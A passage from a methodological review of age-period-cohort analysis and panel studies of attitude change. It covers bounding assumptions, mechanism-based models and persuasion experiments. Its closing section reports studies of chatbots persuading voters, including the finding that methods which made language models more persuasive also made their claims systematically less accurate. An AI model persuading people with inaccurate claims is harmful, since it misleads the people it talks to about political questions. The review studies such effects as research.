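| Reference groups: oldest age, last survey, newest cohort | −18.3 | +18.3 | +1.7 |

All three rows fit the table exactly, yet the cohort effect in the second is six times as large as in the third. If the cohort explanation were true, the correct cohort effect would be +20, far higher than in any of the three rows.

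*The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (Luo, Hodges and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed data from three published studies and found the same instability. In one study, which used GSS vocabulary scores from 1976 to 2000, vocabulary showed little trend across cohorts when the effects were set to sum to zero. It declined strongly from earlier to later cohorts when the first groups were the reference, and rose consistently when the last groups were. In another study, of trust in other people, the original researchers had found that trust rose across cohorts born between 1892 and 1942. That rise disappeared when the first groups were the reference. Luo and colleagues also proved that any point on the line becomes the "intrinsic" estimate under some coding.

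Land, Fu and colleagues (2016) defended the method in a reply in the same journal, *Playing With the Rules and Making Misleading Statements*. They argued that the estimator is defined only for effects that sum to zero, a long-standing convention for tables of this kind, so results from other codings are irrelevant to it. Analysts can implement the convention in several ways, depending on which category they omit from the calculation. Land, Fu and colleagues tried two of these on American mortality data and got almost identical results.

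This reply shows that analysts who follow the convention will usually agree, but it gives no reason to think their shared answer is true. The answer also still depends on the shape of the data, as Land and colleagues accept. If we add a 1980 survey to the 60/40/20 table, with approval of 40%, 20% and 0%, the existing pattern continues exactly. Yet with the approved coding, the estimated cohort effect falls from 6.25 to 5, although the underlying process has not changed.

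Land and colleagues concede that the model needs a constraint "whose validity cannot be tested with any data", and that researchers should not use theirs without considering whether it is reasonable in context. They object to critics who hold the method to a standard that no method could meet. That objection is partly fair, but an analyst who must defend a constraint in context will find it easier to defend a statement about aging or upbringing than one about the smallest sum of squares.

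### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical age-period-cohort models, which Yang and Land also introduced, are another popular choice. They describe the effect of age as a smooth curve and treat each survey year and each cohort as a random deviation from that curve. *Blame it on my youth*, a study of the origins of attitudes towards immigration, states that this approach, with five-year cohorts, "overcomes" the identification problem.

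Bell and Jones (2017), in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*, explain that the procedure for fitting such a model penalizes large random deviations. In their example, a study of American obesity, the surveys ran from 1976 to 2002, a span of 26 years, while respondents' birth years spanned 95 years. If obesity rises by one unit a year, attributing the rise to cohorts requires deviations that cover 95 units from one end to the other, while attributing it to survey years requires only 26. The model therefore tends to attribute the rise to survey years, and the age curve can adjust to compensate because the procedure does not penalize its slope.

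Bell and Jones tested this explanation on data from the obesity study's survey, extended to 2014. With the full data, they reproduced the study's result, a nearly straight rise across survey years and almost no trend across cohorts. When they instead used samples that covered all 39 survey years but only ten years of births, the same model showed the rise across cohorts and a flat trend across survey years.

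Because the GSS and similar surveys cover many more birth years than survey years, the bias usually flattens the estimated cohort trend. Fosse and Winship fitted hierarchical models to GSS data on trust, vocabulary and having no party affiliation, and the cohort trend was close to flat each time. This is a serious defect for research on cohort replacement, because the model will tend to show no overall trend across cohorts even when lasting differences between them are what is changing the population.

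In *Clarifying Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort Models*, Reither, Land and colleagues (2015) responded to an earlier round of this criticism by arguing that the models perform well when their basic assumptions hold, and that Bell and Jones had tested them on contrived data that violated those assumptions. They said a careful analyst would have used simple graphs and model-selection statistics, which weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, to discover that the simulated data contained no period effects. When Reither and colleagues used a model suited to the simulated data, they recovered the true effects.

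Bell and Jones answered that such checks can detect only bends and jumps. Data with bends and jumps may also contain straight trends that the model assigns to the wrong cause. For example, two models fit the 60/40/20 table exactly. One uses only four cohort averages. The other uses only age and period effects, and also needs four numbers: a starting level, two differences between age groups and one difference between dates. A statistic that weighs fit against the number of parameters would therefore rate the models equally good, although one attributes everything to cohorts and the other attributes nothing to them.

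Both methods are still in use. *Trends of domestic violence against women in China* uses a hierarchical model to address the identification problem, and *Global burden of hearing loss in people aged 60 years and older* uses the intrinsic estimator to assess the three effects separately. Anyone relying on such estimates should ask what the method assumed about the straight-line part of each effect, and whether there is reason to believe it.

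### Why larger samples and panels do not help

A larger sample would not solve this problem, because it reduces only random error. If a million people had answered each of the surveys behind the 60/40/20 table, we would know almost exactly that a + p is zero and that c − a is 20, but the cohort and aging explanations would both still fit. More survey rounds help researchers find bends and sudden changes but leave the straight-line effects as uncertain as before.

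Panels show which individuals changed their answers, but every member grows a year older with each year that passes, so a steady change in their answers still measures a + p. Fosse and Winship call it a mistake to believe that panels are immune to the identification problem. Adding cohorts to the panel lets researchers compare people of different ages on the same date, but those people were also born in different years.

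## Narrowing the answer with stated assumptions

The data behind the 60/40/20 table fit a line of explanations, some implying that the newest adults will keep their 80% approval and others that they won't. An analyst can shorten that line with an assumption from outside the data, for example that nobody becomes more approving just by growing older. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure called bounding, which uses stated assumptions to narrow the range of possible effects without claiming a single estimate.

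### The bounding procedure

Bounding has three steps:

1. Estimate the sums a + p and p + c, along with the bends in the age, period and cohort patterns. If the analyst fits a regression with straight-line effects for age and birth year but none for the date, the age slope equals a + p and the birth-year slope equals p + c.
2. Draw the line of solutions that these sums allow.
3. Assume something about the sign, size or shape of one effect, and read off the limits on the other two.

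Fosse and Winship draw the line on a flat graph, with the period effect along the bottom, the age effect up the left side and the cohort effect up the right side. The line always slopes downward, because raising the period effect by one point lowers the other two by one point each. In their main example, a + p = 3 and p + c = −2. These are four of the points on the line:

| Period effect (p) | Age effect (a) | Cohort effect (c) |
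|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | −2 | −7 |

In their review of the field, Fosse and Winship imagine that the outcome is a political scale where higher scores are further left. If an analyst assumes that people move right as they age, then a is below zero, and only the part of the line beyond the third row remains, where p exceeds 3 and c is below −5. From this one assumption, the analyst can conclude that events pushed people left and that later cohorts lean further right.

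A single assumption about sign leaves the range open at one end, since p could be 4 or 400. Assuming a range for one term closes it. If a lies between 0 and 2, then p lies between 1 and 3, and c between −5 and −3. Two assumptions about sign can also close the range. If neither a nor p is negative, both lie between 0 and 3, and c lies between −5 and −2.

For the 60/40/20 table, a + p = 0 and p + c = 20, in points per 20 years.

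| Assumption | Aging | Events | Being born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging does not raise approval | 0 or less | 0 or more | +20 or less |
| The same, and later cohorts are not less approving | −20 to 0 | 0 to +20 | 0 to +20 |
| Aging lowers approval by 0 to 5 points | −5 to 0 | 0 to +5 | +15 to +20 |

If events stop affecting approval after 2020, the newest adults will be at 80% plus the aging effect by 2040. Under the assumptions in the middle row, they will be between 60% and 80%, and under the assumption in the bottom row, between 75% and 80%. The narrower range is credible only if there is good evidence for the limit of 5 points.

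### Assumptions about shape

Analysts often know more about the shape of an effect than about its size. For instance, they may be confident that the effect never declines with age without knowing how fast it rises. The bends in the data then show how steep the underlying slope must be.

Fosse and Winship give an example with eight age groups. The outcome changes from each group to the next by 5, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1.5 and −1.5, measured relative to a straight line with unknown slope a. If the outcome never falls with age, a must be at least 2 to offset the steepest drop. Because a + p = 2 and p + c = 1, where p and c are the period and cohort slopes, p is at most 0 and c is at least 1. They then add a weaker assumption, that the period effect did not fall at every step. Given the bends in their period pattern, p must be above −1, so a is between 2 and 3 and c is between 1 and 2.

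A single age group sets the limit here, so an unusual sample in that group could move it. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the pattern first. They also warn that bounds are too narrow if analysts ignore sampling error, and recommend estimating that error by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data.

Researchers studying homicide arrests among American men from 1980 to 2012 first assumed that arrests rise with age until 20–24 and fall afterwards. The cohort effect could then lie anywhere between about −1.5 and 1.4, so its sign was still unknown. Next they assumed that the period effect did not fall at every step between the early 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This narrowed the cohort effect to between about −1.5 and −0.7. The conclusion that later cohorts were less violent therefore depends on the assumption about the period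 when crack was spreading.

### Bounding applied to German attitudes

*Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* (Rohrer, 2025) recommends bounding because it makes assumptions especially easy to see, and demonstrates it on attitudes toward working mothers in the German General Social Survey. Rohrer's shorter introduction in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) describes assumptions of increasing strength. An analyst might assume that an outcome falls with age overall, that it falls after a certain age, or that it never rises at any step after that age. Rohrer notes that the last kind, combined with the bends, often narrows the answer considerably. The result is a band of possible curves for each effect.

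*A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* uses 544,537 yearly answers from the German Socio-Economic Panel, collected between 1994 and 2020, about how much people worry about crime. The single assumption that worry is unlikely to decrease from late adolescence into adulthood was enough to identify a declining period trend. Narrowing the age and cohort effects may need further assumptions.

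### Measuring the causes instead

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008) proposes measuring the mechanisms that produce age, period and cohort effects, such as retirement, recessions and schooling. The method relies on a result by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For example, if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate its effect on cancer by multiplying the effect of smoking on tar by the effect of tar on cancer. This works even if they cannot measure other factors that influence both smoking and cancer.

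Researchers need to measure all the mechanisms behind only one of the three effects, because the sums then give the other two. Suppose they measured every way aging changes approval in the 60/40/20 country and found a total effect of −4 points per 20 years. Events must then have added 4 points, and being born 20 years later must add 16.

Winship and Harding tested the approach on political alienation, using American election surveys from 1956 to 1980. The 1,705 respondents, all married white men aged 29 to 56, said whether they thought public officials cared about the views of people like them. A simple model with one mechanism for each effect (church attendance for age, employment for period, education for cohort) fitted the data badly. A model that added the Watergate scandal, the president's party, unemployment and cohort size fitted well.

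They then compared men born in 1936–39 and interviewed in 1976 with men born in 1908–11 and interviewed in 1960. On their scale of alienation, period effects added 0.89 points, cohort effects subtracted 0.16 and age added 0.01. Watergate (0.49) and the absence of a Republican president (0.36) accounted for most of the period effect.

The second of those figures shows why a good fit is not enough. Winship and Harding code 1976 as a year without a Republican president, although Gerald Ford, a Republican, was in office. Their variable separates 1956 and 1960 from the later surveys, so the 0.36 points could reflect anything else that distinguished those two years. The estimate that period mattered most may still be right, but it does not establish that the president's party was the reason.

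### Gender-role attitudes in Germany

Lois (2020), in *Gender Role Attitudes in Germany, 1982-2016*, applied the mechanism-based approach to the survey that Rohrer used. The data cover nine rounds and 26,389 people. Lois analyzed two four-point scales. One measures traditional gender ideology, such as the belief that men should earn the money while women look after the home. The other measures how far people think young children suffer when their mothers work.

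Lois assumed that age affects these attitudes only through work and family life. The mechanisms are the employment status of respondents and their spouses, which includes still being in education, and whether respondents are married and live with children. Date and birth year can also affect attitudes directly.

The calculation multiplies the effects along each path. Among West German women, those aged 62 and over were about 40 percentage points less likely to work full-time than those aged 18 to 28. Women who worked full-time scored 0.36 points lower on traditional ideology than women who did not work. Multiplying the two gives an increase in traditional ideology of about 0.15 points by the oldest age group. Adding up all of Lois's paths gives a total increase of about 0.3 points.

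The other two effects were larger. Between 1982 and 2016, the period effect lowered West German women's traditionalism by 0.61 points. The cohort effect was 0.82 points lower for women born in 1961–65 than for those born in 1921–25. But the decline across cohorts stopped from about the 1956–60 cohort among West German men and the 1966–70 cohort among women. Earlier German studies, most of which left age out, reported that every new cohort was more liberal than the last.

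On mothers' employment, the topic of Rohrer's example, the cohort effects were weaker and differed between groups:

- West German women born between 1941 and 1970 were the least worried about children with working mothers.
- West German men became steadily less worried from one cohort to the next.
- East German women born from 1971 onwards were more worried than those who grew up in the German Democratic Republic, where the state promoted mothers' employment.
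- East German men showed no systematic cohort effect.

Lois and Rohrer use the same survey to study related questions but make different kinds of assumption. Lois assumes that aging works entirely through work and family, and obtains one curve for each effect. Rohrer's bounding approach requires only an assumption about the direction, size or shape of an effect, and gives a range. Anyone who doubts Lois's assumption should treat the resulting curves as one point on the line of solutions, and ask how far the truth could lie from it.

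### When a mechanism is missing

We can estimate that distance from Lois's figures. Suppose aging also makes West German women less traditional by 0.01 points a year, in some way unrelated to work or family. The sums must stay the same, so the period effect over the 34 years shrinks from −0.61 to about −0.27. In Lois's estimates, women born in 1986–98 are 0.15 points more traditional than those born in 1961–65. With the extra aging effect, they are instead about 0.14 points less traditional, so the liberal trend across cohorts continues.

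An unmeasured effect of that size would add up to half a point over 50 years, more than all of Lois's measured paths combined and in the opposite direction. That may be too large to believe, but an effect half that size would make the two cohorts roughly equal. The finding that liberalization slowed is more secure than the finding that it stopped, because a slowdown is a bend in the trend, and an unmeasured straight-line effect cannot create a bend.

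Lois reports good fit on three of four measures, and the fourth is a significance test that nearly always rejects models in samples this large. But such measures could hardly detect the missing age effect, because the model already includes date and birth year, which together can reproduce any straight-line effect of age.

Lois also acknowledges that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Parenthood may make people more traditional, or traditional people may be more likely to become parents. If the second is true, multiplying along the path overstates the effect of aging.

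When researchers suspect that a model is missing a mechanism, they can sometimes treat its estimate as a limit. Fosse and Winship used General Social Survey data to estimate the cohort effect on the vocabulary scores of 23,824 white men born in the United States. If vocabulary does not shrink with age, the effect is at least 0.51. A model with education as the mechanism gave an estimate of 0.89. But later cohorts also watched more television and read fewer newspapers, which probably held their vocabulary back, so Fosse and Winship treated 0.89 as an upper limit. Under these assumptions, the effect is between 0.51 and 0.89, and therefore positive.

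### When the assumption decides the result

Two analysts of the 60/40/20 table could reach opposite conclusions about events by choosing different assumptions. An analyst who assumes that aging does not raise approval will conclude that events did not lower it, while one who assumes that aging does not lower approval will conclude that events did not raise it. The data fit both assumptions, and each analyst could present theirs as modest.

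*The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality* examined two measures of tolerance over more than four decades and traced the conflicting results of earlier studies to assumptions that those studies neither stated nor justified. Stating an assumption lets readers object to it, but does not prevent an analyst from trying several and publishing the most convenient one. Writing down the assumption and its justification before estimating the sums would make that harder.

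An assumption made in good faith can also be wrong because nobody has thought of the relevant cause. In their research on political alienation, Kahn and Mason rejected a model with cohort effects because they knew of no reason why the oldest cohort should be the most alienated. Winship and Harding later identified a plausible reason, which was that older cohorts had less education.

### When events affect ages differently

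Both approaches usually assume that an event has the same effect at every age, which Rohrer's introduction concedes may be unrealistic. In an invented example where this assumption fails, age and birth year do not affect approval by themselves, but an event after 2000 raises it by 30 points among the youngest adults of 2020, by 10 points among the middle-aged and not at all among the old.

| Age group | 2000 | 2020 |
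|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 40% | 70% |
| 40–59 | 40% | 50% |
| 60–79 | 40% | 40% |

An ordinary age-period-cohort model fits this table exactly. Suppose the analyst correctly assumes that approval never falls with age. Approval in the cohort born in 1941–1960 stayed at 40%, so if events had raised it, aging must have lowered it again. Because the assumption rules that out, the analyst concludes that events did not raise approval, although an event caused the entire increase.

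With only three age groups and two surveys, the model can fit any figures, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is correct. More survey rounds allow a partial check. If an event produces a sudden jump among the young and none among the old, the analyst should report the age groups separately rather than apply bounds that assume the same effect in every group.

### What a report must state

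Fosse and Winship advise researchers to publish what the data settle before adding any assumptions. Together with the failures above, this suggests that a report should contain:

1. The estimated sums a + p and p + c, with their sampling error and the unit of time.
2. The bends in each pattern, and any smoothing.
3. Every assumption in plain words, the evidence for it, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the results.
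4. The resulting range for all three effects, including any whose sign remains open.
5. The weakest change in the assumptions that would overturn the main conclusion.
6. Whether the model allows events to affect some ages more than others, and what checks the analyst made.
7. For a mechanism-based model, which effect the mechanisms supposedly explain in full, and how large a missing path would have to be to alter the result.

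Publishing the sums also lets readers check the arithmetic. In the homicide study, Fosse and Winship give −2.151 as the lower limit of the period effect under their stronger assumptions. Since p + c is −1.774, a period effect of that size would make the cohort effect about +0.38, well outside the range they give for it. −2.151 fits as the upper limit of the age effect, so its use here is probably a misprint.

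For the 60/40/20 table, a short report could read: "Per 20 years, a + p = 0 and p + c = 20. If aging lowers approval by 0 to 5 points, being born 20 years later raises it by 15 to 20 points. If aging could lower approval by as much as 20 points, the difference between cohorts could be zero."

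## Finding out whether individuals changed and whether persuasion changed them

Change within a cohort is a net figure in which opposite changes can cancel out, so researchers need a panel to find out which individuals changed. But people in a panel often give different answers to the same question without having changed their minds.

### Two models of how people answer

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) predicts how people's answers would behave across successive interviews under two models, active updating and settled dispositions. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it for whatever has influenced them since. The adjustment lasts, so the new answer becomes the starting point for the next one. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline. Events, moods and misread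 questions move individual answers away from it, but the effect is gone by the next interview.

"Updating" here means any lasting change, whether it came from an argument, a new job or friends' opinions. "Settled" means that a person's answers may change but the changes don't last, so the settled model also fits someone who has no real opinion and answers almost at random.

Two interviews are not enough to tell the models apart. Suppose someone rates a practice 4 out of 10 in 2006 and 8 in 2008. They may have changed their mind for good, or their answers may have fallen below and then above a stable baseline of 6. A third interview in 2010 helps because the models predict different answers. The active updating model predicts 8, the most recent answer, while the settled dispositions model predicts 6, the average of the two, because under that model both earlier answers are equally informative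 about the baseline.

Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The weight φ (phi) is 0.5 if people only vary around a baseline, and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is zero if everyone answers at random. With φ at 0.62, β at 1 and no constant, the prediction for the person above is about 6.5, much closer to the settled model's prediction than to the updating model's.

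For a yes-or-no question, a researcher can do much the same by counting how many of the people who switched answers between the first and second interviews give their new answer again in the third. Under active updating nearly all of them should, but under the settled model half should, because the untypical answer is as likely to have been the first as the second.

### What the General Social Survey panels show

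Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 items from the GSS panels of 2006 to 2014. In each panel, the same adults were interviewed three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. Most φ estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6.

Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is the question of whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, which had a higher φ than three-quarters of the items. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. Under the settled model, about 129 of them would repeat the new answer in the third, and 147 did. From the difference, they conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change.

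That count is probably too low, even on their own assumptions. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 were only wavering, half of the 220 would also have repeated their new answer, for a total of 147 people. The estimate should therefore be closer to 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey report rates below 1% for most items and below 5% for all. Even if these rates were doubled, lasting change would still be uncommon over a period this short.

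There were exceptions. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating, in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians endorsed same-sex marriage. Party affiliation showed more lasting change than ideology did. So did some habits that other people or physical objects help maintain, such as attending church, going to bars and owning a gun.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) then tested the same items using all three answers, instead of only predicting the last. If changes persist, as in the updating model, answers from consecutive interviews should resemble each other more than answers from the first and third. If people only vary around a baseline, as in the settled model, every pair should be equally similar. Each panel was treated separately, giving 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted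 better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive.

Of the 176 items that appeared in all three panels, 69 favored the settled model every time. Only three favored updating every time: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. (One sentence in Vaisey and Kiley's discussion describes the 69 as favoring active updating, which contradicts their results and must be a slip.) The agreement with the earlier study shows that the conclusion holds under a different method, but it is not a replication in new data, because both studies used the same items and respondents.

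### What short panels can miss

Opinions that change slowly but lastingly can look almost settled in a four-year panel. Imagine a question that divides people evenly, on which 2% of each side switch to the other every two years, with no tendency to return to a baseline. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong because of misunderstandings or slips. Every real change in this population follows the updating model, yet φ comes out at about 0.58. The correlation between answers is 0.78 for neighboring interviews and 0.75 for the first and third, a difference that would be easy to miss in a modest sample. After 20 years, about 17% of people would be on the opposite side from where they began. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, and they treat their method as a way of detecting updating rather than measuring how much there is.

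The equation can also miss a shift that moves everybody together. If every person's rating rises by one point and stays there, the constant can account for the rise and φ need not change. This may have affected Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion about attitudes to legalizing marijuana. They found only weak updating and inferred that cohort replacement was the main cause of the change. But support in the GSS rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. If a sixth of adults are replaced in a decade, as in the invented countries above, turnover could add at most 17 points, and only if every departing adult opposed legalization and every new one supported it. If support were 40 points higher among new adults than among departing ones, which is more realistic, turnover would add about seven points. Much of the rise must have happened within cohorts.

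The marijuana figures come from Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, who examine what else a panel average can conceal. They break average change into three parts and multiply them: the share of people who changed, how far those people moved, and the balance between the two directions. Very different histories can give the same product. Each of these produces an average rise of 0.25 standard deviations:

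| Share who changed | Distance moved (standard deviations) | Direction | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | all upward | 0.25 |
| 12.5% | 2 | all upward | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 62.5% up, 37.5% down | 0.25 |

They simulated a million datasets to see which histories could have produced the marijuana answers, and kept the 911 that most resembled the real one. In these, most people who changed moved towards legalization. But small changes in many people fitted the data about as well as large changes in a few.

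Identifying the individuals who changed is harder still. Keskintürk and colleagues simulated panels in which they knew who had changed, then tried to pick those people out from their answers. They found 43% of them in the marijuana simulations, 36% in simulations of abortion attitudes, and 61% in simulations of a question on immigration spending, which were modeled on a panel with 17 interviews. A researcher who wanted to ask people why they changed would therefore miss between 39% and 64% of those who did.

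With more interviews, researchers can define change more strictly. Vaisey proposes counting a change as real if a person crosses the midpoint of an agree–disagree scale and doesn't cross back, and as vacillation if they cross more than once. This excludes much of the noise, but also any lasting move from strong to mild agreement.

Longer panels also find more lasting change, though not much. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) let each person's answers follow their own straight line over time. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that in Lersch's study this model best fitted 297 of 428 questions from five countries, and a model of settled dispositions best fitted 112. The average person moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

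Edelmann and colleagues argue that it is unhelpful to ask whether adults change, because some nearly always do. They analyzed 609 items from seven panels and set aside short-lived fluctuation. Change within people accounted for a median of 9% of the remaining variance, and no more than 26% on any item. Lasting differences between people accounted for the rest. On more than 80% of the GSS items, change accounted for a smaller share of the variance among college graduates than among other people.

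Even a large social trend can account for a small share of the variance, for the same reason that applied to Hout's measure. Suppose people's baselines on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and everyone moves up one point over three interviews. This would be a considerable change in public opinion but would account for only 4% of the variance.

### Telling persuasion from other lasting change

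Even when a panel shows that a person's answer changed and stayed changed, the change may not be persuasion. To call it that, a researcher needs evidence that:

1. the change lasted;
2. the person's values changed, and not only their answer or what the question referred to;
3. reasons, evidence or argument caused the change;
4. the person considered those reasons, rather than only noticing who held the view.

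Confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government fails the second test. It had the highest φ of all 183 items, but the evidence of lasting change came mainly from the 2008–2012 panel, where φ was 0.95. The president changed between that panel's first two interviews, so people were then judging a different administration, possibly by the same standards as before. In the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely within Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57.

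Having a child, losing a job or caring for a parent can change what people value without anyone arguing with them. Researchers can compare people who went through such an event between two interviews with similar people who did not, and check whether the two groups' answers were diverging before the event. If future parents become more traditional two years before the birth, parenthood itself is unlikely to be the cause. A gap that opens only afterwards suggests that the event mattered, but it may have worked partly through arguments, for example if new parents read about childcare. Interviewers would therefore also need to record what people read and discussed.

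**Conformity.** People who adopt the views around them to fit in should give answers that follow the majority even if they hear no reasons for its view. An experiment could tell one group only what most of their neighbors think, give a second group only the arguments, and give a third neither. If the first group's answers shifted, that would be conformity, or at least deference to other people's judgment. Data on who knows whom also help. Larson and Lewis (2026), in *Networks shape political attitude change*, mapped social networks in sixteen Ugandan villages and surveyed attitudes before and after an exercise meant to warm people towards nearby refugees. Researchers can use a design like this to examine whether people's attitudes move with those of their contacts, but they would still need to know whether the contacts passed on reasons or only approval.

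**Willingness to speak.** People may start to voice a view they have held for years. *When Opinions Polarize Without Persuasion* (2025) models expressed opinions separately from hidden beliefs, and warns that polarized opinions online may not reflect deeper division in what people believe. A list experiment can estimate how many people hold a view without requiring anyone to reveal their own. Each person in one random group reports how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and each person in another does the same for those four plus a statement supporting assisted dying. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, about 50% support it. If direct questions show support rising from 30% to 50% while the list method gives 50% at both dates, people have become more open about their view but have not changed it.

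Moving a survey from face-to-face interviews to the web can also make values appear to change when they haven't. To measure this effect, researchers can randomly assign people to one mode or the other on the same date. If 56% approve on the web and 50% in person, researchers should expect approval to jump six points when the survey moves online, even if nobody's values change. Without such a test, a jump that appears only among panel members who switched mode is a strong warning sign that the switch caused it.

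Repeated interviews may also influence participants by prompting them to think about the topic or read up on it. Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting change as updating, even if the interviews caused it. Such a change would distort estimates for the wider population, and comparing participants with a fresh sample interviewed on the same date would help reveal it.

### Persuasion experiments with follow-ups

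Experimenters can meet the third criterion directly by giving an argument to a random half of the participants. To meet the first, they have to follow up with the participants later.

The best-known field study of this kind is Broockman and Kalla's *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers in Miami talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes, asking them to recall being judged for being different and to relate this to the treatment of transgender people. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments on this technique, known as deep canvassing. The effects lasted at least four months but were small, at about 0.08 standard deviations. Similar conversations without the exchange of personal stories had no detectable effect.

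Written arguments can also have lasting effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that opinion pieces moved readers on the issue discussed but hardly at all on other issues. This suggests that readers responded to the particular argument rather than just moving towards the writer's side in general. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* notes that such effects may still fade if people forget the information or encounter opposing framings of the issue in the following days and weeks.

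Conversational AI has since made much larger experiments possible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for an average of nine minutes. One of these models, GPT-4o, was about 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes experiments with chatbots on voters, including around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The outcome was how warmly they felt towards Republicans, not their views on policy.

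| Study | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, op-eds | about 0.5 on a 7-point scale | 1 month | a clear effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 10 points out of 100 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | 2–3 points out of 100 | 1 month | about a third |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | large | 1 week | about 0.15 standard deviations |

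Comparisons between such different experiments are rough, and a month is short beside the decades over which cohorts replace one another.

The newest of the large studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, so it influenced people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

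*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behavior. Behavior is useful evidence for the second criterion because signing or donating takes more commitment than ticking a box. But a donation made minutes after a conversation may reflect a passing mood.

These experiments don't necessarily contradict the panel studies. Few people spend nine minutes hearing the best case against their view on a given issue, and much of the effect fades within weeks. The remaining effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary wavering in a panel with interviews two years apart.

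The experiments also cannot show that persuasion caused a past trend. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, of which 4 last. Every adult would need five such conversations to produce the 20-point rise in Country W, and the effects would have to add up and never fade further. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, which tested climate change messages on 2,588 people, gives reason to doubt that they would. It compared one message with three and followed the effects for up to ten weeks. Repetition made persuasion more durable only in the short term.

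### Whether accurate reasons did the work

Information seems to account for much of AI's persuasive power. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions. The most effective, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than one point. Telling the models to use deep canvassing worked less well than the simple instruction, but text chats about policy are a poor test of a method designed for face-to-face conversations about prejudice.

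Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2026 study. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its advantage over the debaters, who had by then practiced against it, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The amount of material therefore matters a great deal, but this result doesn't establish that people weighed each claim. A long list of facts may also persuade by making the writer look well informed.

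Claims also don't have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. Someone who changes their mind after considering a false claim has still been persuaded in the sense used here, so a model of changing values should include the accuracy of the reasons as a separate variable. To test whether accuracy matters, an experimenter could randomly assign true and false claims, later correct the false ones, and see whether people return to their old view.

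Memory is a less reliable guide. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis, followed people for up to 18 weeks after a dialogue with an AI and found that vivid memories of the conversation predicted a change of attitude, but accurate memory of the argument did not. The experience of the conversation may have mattered more than its content, but people can also weigh an argument properly, adopt its conclusion and then forget the reasoning, as many do with what they learned at school.

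### When persuasion happens before adulthood

Persuasion and cohort replacement can both contribute to the same change, because a new cohort may differ from its elders as a result of what persuaded its members when they were young. In Country R, adults never changed their minds, and the cohort born from 1981 to 2000 entered adulthood with 70% support for assisted dying. Suppose only 50% of its members had supported the practice at age 15, and arguments they met at school and online convinced another 20% of the cohort before they turned 20. A survey of adults would not record this shift, so the decomposition would attribute the whole rise in Country R to turnover, even though persuasion had produced part of the difference between the cohorts.

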